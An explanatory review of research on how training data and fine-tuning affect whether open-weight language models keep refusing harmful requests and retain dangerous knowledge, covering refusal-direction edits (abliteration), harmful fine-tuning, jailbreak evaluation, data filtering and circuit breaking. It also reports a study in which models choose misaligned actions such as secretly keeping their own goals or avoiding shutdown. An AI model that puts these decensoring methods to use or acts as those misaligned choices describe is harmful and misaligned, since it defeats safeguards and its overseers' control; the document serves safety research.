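# How training data and fine-tuning affect whether an open model stays safe

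## What refusal is and the ways it can change

A large language model produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and most open-weight models built for conversation refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Anyone with the weights can change them until the model largely stops refusing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the number of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands. It takes experiments to find out what remains after such a change, and whether the text a model learned from limits the change.

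The question is more pressing for open-weight models than for closed ones, which a company runs on its own servers. The company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer may publish filters alongside an open model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily switch them off. The remaining protection is whatever training has put into the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judges the technical safeguards available there to be immature.

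### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data for every stage, which most developers of open-weight models do not do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The smaller model then trains on 50 billion more tokens to get used to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. According to research reviewed by Casper and colleagues, a model gains most of its core knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove later.

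The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One part is safety fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This part can be small, as it was for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, used about 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 90,000, or 4%, came from safety collections. In the next stage, the Think models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and about 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts concerned safety. The final stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded good answers in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and had no safety category.

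Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models stage by stage. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. For the Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning, the figure was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the final model. On a second collection, AILuminate, the corresponding figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The improvement came in the first fine-tuning stage, and the later stages reversed a small part of it. These figures are based on one response per request, judged by another language model. They reflect whole training stages, so the effect of the safety examples cannot be separated from that of the other fine-tuning data. The base model also did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of SORRY-Bench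 requests, because only answers that give substantive help count as unsafe, and off-topic answers score as safe.

A developer can influence refusal in both pretraining and post-training. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI removed some text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards before pretraining, then taught the models to refuse unsafe requests in post-training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that malicious actors can fine-tune the models after release, when the company no longer controls their training. To estimate what such actors might obtain, OpenAI trained adversarial versions of the larger model.

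### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where related inputs tend to lie near one another. The refusal direction is the line through this space along which requests the model refuses differ, on average, from requests it answers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on a single direction in each model's activations. Suppressing this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them decline harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The refusals of harmless requests show that the direction helps cause refusal. They are also an extreme case of over-refusal,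 the habit of declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Abliteration is the common name for an activation edit that suppresses refusal. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) studied 13 models from five families, all from 2024 or earlier. Later studies report signs that refusal has more than one internal component. Even if the 2024 finding holds fully, it concerns whether a model declines requests, not what the model learned in pretraining.

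### Three kinds of change

Extra software can apply an activation edit each time the model runs. This leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the refusals come back when the user turns the software off. The same edit can also be made in the weights, so that the model never produces the suppressed component.

Editing the model at run time and editing its weights are two forms of the same intervention. Similarly, if one step of a calculation produces a number and the next always subtracts a fixed share of it, building the subtraction into the first step gives the same result for every input. Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence for their edit, so measurements of the run-time form also apply to the weight form. The two forms differ in practice because editing the weights produces an ordinary model file, which its maker can upload and strangers can use without extra software or knowing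 how it was made.

Further training instead adjusts the weights in response to examples, and the outcome depends on what the examples contain. Training on refusals should strengthen refusal, while training on compliant answers to harmful requests should weaken it. Training on specialist biology papers can add knowledge. Benign fine-tuning, for instance on school mathematics, can disturb refusal as a side effect. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which both benign and hostile fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, and about ten more in which the contents of the data strongly affected how well hostile fine-tuning worked.

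Knowing that a model was fine-tuned is of little use in judging its safety without also knowing what it was fine-tuned on. The Olmo 3 family is a rough example. Its makers also trained several versions directly from the base model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe answers at 39.0% for the base model, compared with 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The training objectives differed along with the data, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the data.

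Decensoring is the broader term for any change that makes a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. A model labeled decensored may have undergone an activation edit, further training, or both.

### Willingness and dangerous knowledge

A model gives a useful answer to a harmful request only if it has both willingness and dangerous knowledge. Willingness is its tendency to comply, whether or not it can answer well. Dangerous knowledge is the facts and skills that would make the answer useful. Here, a model "knows" something if it can produce the correct information without being given it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction. It suggests that attempting to comply requires no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents. This may be why filtering those documents seems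 to affect knowledge and willingness differently.

Take a request for the details of a hazardous laboratory procedure. There are four possible cases.

| | Does not know the procedure | Knows the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | Declines, and had little to give | Declines an answer it could have given |
| **Complies** | Gives a fluent answer that is wrong or vague | Gives a useful harmful answer |

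An activation edit that suppresses refusal moves a model from the top row to the bottom row but leaves it in the same column. This is enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer if the model knows the procedure, but a model that does not know it will comply and answer incompetently. The edit cannot move a model from the left column to the right because it supplies no text from which the model could learn the procedure. Further training can move a model between rows or between columns, if someone has suitable data.

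The distinction between the columns is less firm than the table makes it look. A user can supply information the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that models which had never learned certain biological material could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They add that a person with a search tool could have read the passage directly, so the model's contribution may be small. A model can also appear ignorant when a safeguard is only suppressing what it learned. Casper and colleagues report that other researchers have consistently undone the leading "unlearning" methods, which aim to make a trained model forget, within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Such a model belongs in the right-hand column, even if it appears ignorant in tests before anyone modifies it.

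### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful test requests that it complies with, so a lower ASR is safer. On the same set of harmful requests, the two rates would add up to 100% if every reply were either a clean refusal or full compliance.

Many replies neither refuse nor comply. Some evaluators look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which catches familiar refusals but counts gibberish as an answer. Arditi and colleagues used this method and, because of its limits, added a second score from a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Phrase matching can also count a reply as a refusal when it opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful material. For that reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal, not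 the final measure of safety. When a model shows its reasoning, that reasoning can contain the help that the final answer withholds.

Researchers must also choose what counts as a successful attack. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a range, from a reply that merely fails to refuse, even if it is wrong, to one that is correct, complete and usable. Studies that use different definitions can report very different figures for the same model, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of evaluator can materially alter the conclusion. ASRs from different papers are not safely comparable unless the papers used the same test and the same judge.

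The same fall in refusals can lead to very different increases in harm, as an invented example shows. Two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and answer the other 10. After the same activation edit, each refuses 10 and answers 90. For both models, the refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 10%, and an attack success rate (ASR) that counts every non-refusal has risen from 10% to 90%. An expert then reads the answers. The first model learned the relevant subjects in pretraining, and 60% of its answers are correct and complete, so it gives 6 useful harmful answers before the edit and 54 after. The second model never saw most of that material, and only 10% of its answers are useful, so it gives 1 before the edit and 9 after. The same 80-point fall in refusals therefore adds 48 useful harmful answers in the first model and 8 in the second.

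Measurements have found a gap between getting a model to answer and getting a useful answer, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that earlier automated tests significantly overstated the success of jailbreaks, partly because the jailbreaks that defeated safety fine-tuning tended to make the model less capable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, applied eight jailbreaks, and marked the models' responses to questions with known answers. The jailbreaks got past the refusal to do mathematics, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. An activation edit may not cause the same loss, because it leaves the wording of the request unchanged. Arditi and colleagues report that theirs had minimal effect on the models'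 other capabilities. A refusal rate therefore doesn't measure whether an edited model's harmful answers are useful, which has to be tested separately.

The first remaining question is whether choices about data, in pretraining or later fine-tuning, change how safe a model stays after someone modifies it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much modification it withstands before it fails, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists curating training data among the ways to improve it. The second question is whether the same activation edit has the same decensoring effect on models with different training histories, or whether the result also depends on what each model learned before and after the edit.

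## Pretraining experiments on willingness to comply

To test whether pretraining data affects a model's willingness to comply, researchers can train several models from scratch on different text and give them all the same later training. The main difference between the finished models is then the text they learned from. Training from scratch is expensive, so these experiments use models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Even so, one run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in the largest study below took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

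### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They varied how they handled the harmful part of the web pages.

To find that part, they scored text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample using a rubric, and two cheaper classifiers scored the rest. Each document kept the higher of the two classifiers' scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags some harmless text. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 as a scorer, but it gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

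Text with a score of 0 stayed unchanged. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context about why the subject is sensitive. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

The researchers used text with scores of 4 and 5 as material for refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into moral education texts, which make the same points in the style of an article or a lesson. In a further version, they inserted a special marker, called a harmfulness tag, at random points only in the unsafe text.

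All the models then went through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests and here included examples of refusal. Right after this, every model had an ASR near zero on standard sets of harmful requests. Their ASRs diverged only after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety. Maini and colleagues therefore measured ASR after that step to test how much each kind of text contributed.

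| Pretraining text | ASR after GSM8K fine-tuning | Average score on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, with moral education texts | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing the harmful text raised the ASR by 5 percentage points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe material never learns how to respond to it. The whole improvement came from text they added. Rewritten text lowered the ASR by 10.2 points compared with training on only the safest text, refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5, and moral education by another 5.1. They added these ingredients in only one order, and the measured effect of each might differ in another order.

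The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the examples used in safety fine-tuning, so this experiment partly tests whether a model is more likely to keep refusing after later training if it starts learning to refuse in pretraining. The results suggest that it is, at least when the later training is harmless. Some of the difference existed before instruction tuning. When given harmful passages to continue, the standard base model had an ASR of 44%, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one.

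Safety pretraining barely changed average ability scores. In a test of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained models were no more likely to refuse, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

### How much of the 8% depends on SafeBeam

The paper's headline result is a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%, well below the 20.0% at the bottom of the table. The model with the 8.4% ASR was trained with harmfulness tags, which were designed to work with a particular way of generating text.

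At each step, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable. Maini and colleagues built a version called SafeBeam for their tagged model. For each partial answer, SafeBeam checks how probable the harmfulness tag is as the next token. It discards the half of the candidates for which the tag is most probable and chooses the most likely of the rest. SafeBeam therefore tends to drop an answer before it is complete if it is heading towards text the model associates with the tag.

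SafeBeam runs in the inference software and does not change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can use ordinary decoding instead, as most software already does. For an open-weight model, the relevant figure is therefore the attack success rate without SafeBeam.

The 20.0% must have been measured without SafeBeam, because that model was trained without the tag that SafeBeam looks for. The rate fell 30.4 points in total, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Changes to the text whose effect stays in the weights account for 18.8 of those points, or about 62%. The remaining 11.6 points came with the tags and SafeBeam together. Maini and colleagues chart safety pretraining with and without SafeBeam, but they give no number for the tagged model under ordinary decoding, so those 11.6 points can't be divided exactly between the two.

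Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Beyond Safe Data* that the tags are substantially less effective without SafeBeam. They attribute this to the tags' random placement. A tag can come before the passage it is meant to flag, so the model does not learn to judge what it has just written.

Maini and colleagues also report that a model given tags only during instruction tuning had an ASR of about 30% after GSM8K fine-tuning, compared with about 8% for a model given tags in pretraining. They take this as evidence that safety training has to start early. However, they describe the first model's pretraining as standard. If that model also lacked the rewritten text and the refusal dialogues, the timing of the tags was only one of several differences between the two models.

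In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), five of the same researchers directly tested the timing of the safety texts. They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, on 600 billion tokens. Three models received the safety texts from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, with only safe text before that point. A fourth saw only safe text throughout.

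Under ordinary decoding, the base models that began receiving the safety texts after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This supports the earlier finding that filtering alone can backfire. After GSM8K fine-tuning, starting the safety texts at 20% worked best with ordinary decoding, while starting them immediately worked best with SafeBeam. So the best schedule for a company that controls decoding may not be the best for an open release. Models that started later also saw less safety text, which complicates the comparison, but Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently produce a safer model.

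### Hostile tests of the same models

Fine-tuning on school mathematics damages refusal by accident, but someone who wants to remove refusal can train a model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues did this in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*. They used both fine-tuning and prompting to attack two of the released 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content.

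Filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning on average, and not consistently so. The filtered versions did substantially worse against prompts that contained examples of a model complying. A post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text did protect both models.

This looks like a failed replication of *Safety Pretraining*, but three differences between the tests allow both results to be right.

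| | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning data** | School mathematics | Harmful requests with harmful answers |
| **Models compared** | Raw text, safest text, and safest text with added safety texts | Unfiltered and filtered text |
| **What counts as success** | Compliance with harmful requests | Attempted compliance and how well the attempt succeeds |

The fine-tuning data probably matters most. Mathematics problems contain no examples of answering a harmful request, so training on them doesn't directly oppose the habit of refusing. Every example in the re-test trained the model against that habit, and a model that still refuses after training on mathematics might not after this kind of training.

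O'Brien and colleagues describe their second model only as one trained on filtered data, which fits the safest-text model better than the one with rewritten text, refusals and moral education. If they did use the safest-text model, their re-test agrees with the original ablation, in which filtering alone made matters somewhat worse. The result would also fit their distinction between knowledge and willingness, but it would leave open how well training on the added texts holds up under attack.

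Li, Tang and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote *Safety Pretraining*, tested SafeLM, the released model that combines filtering with rewriting. They compared it with an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model that had also received safety fine-tuning. Both models refused almost all direct requests. After harmful fine-tuning, both had ASRs above 75%, and SafeLM's was still above 60% with SafeBeam switched on.

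SafeLM and the ordinary model differed in post-training as well as pretraining text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pretraining text. The attack was also milder than it could have been, because Li, Tang and colleagues mixed a few of each model's original fine-tuning examples into the harmful data. A company offering fine-tuning as a service could do this, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded copy would have no reason to. Even so, more than three-quarters of the harmful requests succeeded.

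Li, Tang and colleagues also tested their own alternative. They split the pretraining text into short segments and inserted a label after each one marking it as safe or unsafe. They wanted the model to check its own writing as it goes and stop when it finds something unsafe. Their post-training used the same format. With ordinary decoding and the same mild attack, the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% after mathematics fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning.

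These figures also depended on the company controlling how the model starts its replies. When Li, Tang and colleagues removed both protections, as a user of an open-weight model can, the ASR rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the method fails under open fine-tuning.

Pretraining on the verdicts still had some effect. A comparison model trained on them only in post-training recognised 80% of unsafe responses, against 91% for the model also trained on them in pretraining. Pretraining also made the model keep producing verdicts for longer under harmful fine-tuning, but a determined user could still remove the behaviour.

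Li, Tang and colleagues also investigated why a model trained on safe text can still comply with harmful requests. They invented a small world of drugs and their effects and trained 135-million-parameter models on descriptions of it. They counted a statement that a certain drug leads to heart failure as harmless, because a patient might need the warning, but they counted naming a drug as harmful when the request was for a way to cause heart failure.

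Removing every harmful statement from the training text did not prevent harmful answers, because the models could infer them by reversing the warnings that remained. After benign fine-tuning, 43.2% of harmful requests succeeded. When the harmful statements were instead rewritten to describe the danger, 62.0% succeeded. Removing all mention of dangerous effects reduced the success rate almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. Adding safety verdicts to the text without harmful statements reduced the success rate to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. The experiment used an artificial world and tiny models, but the difficulty is realistic, because a filter that keeps useful warnings may also keep the information needed for a harmful answer.

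Neither of the 2026 follow-ups tested the *Safety Pretraining* recipe above 1.7 billion parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues scaled their own method to 4 billion parameters and found that it kept its advantage under prompt attacks. They describe SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, which limits what outsiders can check. It is unknown how the recipe would perform in the much larger models people now download.

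### Toxic text and steering

Pretraining on safe text alone gave poor results, so harmful text may be useful in pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that if a model has seen very little toxic language, its internal representation of toxicity may overlap with its representations of other things. Suppressing toxicity would then damage those other representations as well.

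They defined a measure of this overlap called entanglement. Suppose that each feature a model represents has a direction in its activation space, written as a vector v of length 1. The entanglement of feature i is

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j.

The product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement is 0 when a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it is parallel to one of them. Three directions spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 10 degrees of each other, their entanglement rises to about 0.98, and the third can move almost to a right angle with both, which lowers its entanglement to about 0.09.

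Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). This minimum is 0.5 for three features in a plane and about 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the second case. They trained very small models, with a four-dimensional internal space, on sequences generated by three rules. Each rule moved through the same four symbols in a fixed cycle, and together the rules produced 12 features. The researchers made one rule rarer than the others in the training data and trained ten models on each mixture. When the rare rule had little data, its features were highly entangled. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

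To test whether real language behaves in a similar way, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from the internet forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total, depending on the version. Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations were better at distinguishing toxic from harmless text in the 25% version than in the clean version. The researchers did not measure entanglement in these larger models, so the classifier result supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly.

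They then steered the models away from toxicity by editing their activations at run time. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, with a measure of the model's prediction error on ordinary text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Share of toxic text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 28.3 (2.72) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| **10%** | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 8.2 (2.85) | 2.6 (3.23) |

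Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was much less toxic, even when the two models had similar error. Strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 19.8 with an error of 2.88, while medium steering reduced the 4chan model's to 8.2 with an error of 2.85. The benefit peaked when 10% of the training text was toxic. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

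For an open-weight model, results from further training are more relevant than results from run-time edits, because users can switch those edits off. After fine-tuning on example answers, toxicity was slightly lower in the model pretrained with 10% toxic text (37.6) than in the clean model (39.3). The difference was larger after training on pairs of better and worse answers, with toxicity at 27.5 in the model pretrained with toxic text and 38.9 in the clean model.

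These results don't show that toxic text strengthens refusal. The toxicity score measures how offensive text is, and polite instructions for committing a crime could score very low. Li, Chen and colleagues ran only one test of compliance, using 200 harmful requests and automatically generated attack prompts. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained partly on toxic text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That last gap is 15 requests, which could be due to chance, and it appeared only with steering.

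The clearer representation might even help an attacker. A direction that makes toxicity easy to suppress could also make it easy to increase. If refusal worked the same way, a well-separated refusal direction would be easier to remove. Li, Chen and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### Text about AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining text describes AI systems. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

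The test consisted of 4,174 questions that each put the model in a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can build a system that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. 2,671 questions came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered their situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect extended to new situations.

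| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models. All four then received identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of which concerned safety, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the gap between the two remained after post-training, which narrowed it from 36 points to 25. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%.

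The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training, much as Li, Chen and colleagues found for toxicity. Filtering helped in this study, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* it raised the attack success rate. This may be because text about AI systems describes how something like the model behaves, while most harmful web text is about people.

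The questions measure which action a model chooses, and none of them tests refusal. A model could turn down every chance to deceive its developers and still answer a request for help with fraud. The safety examples in post-training, by contrast, mostly concerned misuse and toxic language. The study shows that pretraining text can influence a model's behaviour after post-training, at four times the size of the *Safety Pretraining* models, but its results can't be used to estimate how many harmful requests the models would answer. The choices are also simple, and the training runs were too expensive to repeat to measure chance variation.

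Adding the text only near the end of pretraining gave much of the benefit. When Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens on well-behaved AI in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when such text had been present throughout. Developers can therefore apply the method to a base model they already have. Relatively little text can also push a model the other way. Documents about misaligned AI had a larger effect on base models when added late in training, and some of the models trained this way remained more misaligned after post-training.

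In further experiments, the effect of the aligned documents persisted through harmless fine-tuning. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

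## Pretraining experiments on dangerous knowledge

Removing harmful text from pretraining did little by itself to stop models complying with harmful requests. Filtering can also target what a model knows, so that its answers are of little use even when it complies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., ICLR 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. The architecture, training settings and amount of text were the same, so differences in knowledge between the models come from the filter or from chance.

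The researchers did not train these models to act as assistants or to refuse anything, so a wrong answer points to missing knowledge rather than a refusal. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used harmless background science related to biological threats, which researchers can test and discuss openly.

### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. They used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to search about 15,000 of these papers and extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. After a second check, they kept 6,178 terms that were concentrated in these papers and less common in general biology.

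A text search then checked every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them passed without further review. These made up 91.58% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents. This stage takes very little compute because it only looks up words.

On a set of documents with known labels, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That second figure is probably lower for web text, because relevant documents made up more than a third of the test set and are much rarer on the web. A second stage can keep some of the harmless documents from being removed. A small classifier reads each flagged document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold so low that one slightly suspicious chunk was enough. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in all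 550 billion tokens, building and running the whole filter took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model.

The training data for the two main filtered models differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, a phase with extra scientific and question-answering text. The strong filter used only the word list throughout, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. Even the weak filter therefore removed about one in twelve documents from most of the training text.

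### How the researchers measured knowledge

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. A model can evidently score well above that without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the options without the questions.

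The researchers corrected for this in two ways. They set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also scored 1,076 of the original questions without showing the model the options together, so it could not compare them and pick the odd one out. For each question, they measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

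| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability (average of four tests) | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the full test, the weakly filtered model scores slightly higher than the strongly filtered one. The guessable questions account for that difference, and the strongly filtered model scores higher on the other 868. When the researchers scored the answers separately, both filtered models performed at about chance. Both models still scored about 34% on the harder multiple-choice questions, which could reflect remaining knowledge or clues in the options.

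Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice with exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them barely changed.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and the weakly filtered one lost 0.1. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering helps in general. In another version, the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both phases. That model scored 25.7% with the answers scored separately and 57.4% on general ability, so a developer could probably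 keep more harmless text and lose little protection.

Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues stopped extending its training once it scored above 50% on the full test, where Llama 3.1, a released model of similar size, scores 72%. When the answers are scored separately, the unfiltered model scores only 12 points higher than the strongly filtered one. The experiment shows that a filter can prevent a modest amount of learning. A model trained on many times more text might learn more of the subject from documents that a similar filter misses.

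### Circuit breaking and attacks by fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining. Circuit breaking was also the method that protected both models in their re-test of the *Safety Pretraining* models. It trains a small set of additional weights to keep the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text, and to turn them at right angles to the original ones on text about the forbidden subject, by pushing the cosine of the angle between the two towards 0. Later layers then receive scrambled input when the forbidden subject comes up. In a stronger variant, an adversary disturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted answers, and the model learns to withhold them anyway.

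Without any tampering, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking had slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did when the researchers scored the answers separately. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking leaves knowledge of the subject in the model, and the additional weights only disrupt the model's use of it.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach each model the excluded subjects by fine-tuning it on about 300 million tokens of relevant text for up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Every model's score rose. Models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training, while they report that the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end. Among ten earlier studies of such attacks that they reviewed, the longest run was 3,000 steps and several stopped before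 20.

O'Brien and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model's score under attack stays below the unfiltered baseline, so a filtered model can learn a good deal from the attack and still count as resistant. They hope filtering will hold up against people who have little good training data, but they do not expect it to withstand unlimited training on such data. The attack used less than 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining. However, the fine-tuning text came from the same papers as the test questions, which should have made the attack more effective than training on less closely matched material.

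The contrast was sharper with benign fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the same models on ordinary encyclopaedia text for more than 10,000 steps, the filtered models' scores on the biology test did not change, but the protection from circuit breaking quickly broke down. Someone could therefore undo circuit breaking without any dangerous material, or even by accident, whereas undoing the filtering required text that could teach the model the subject.

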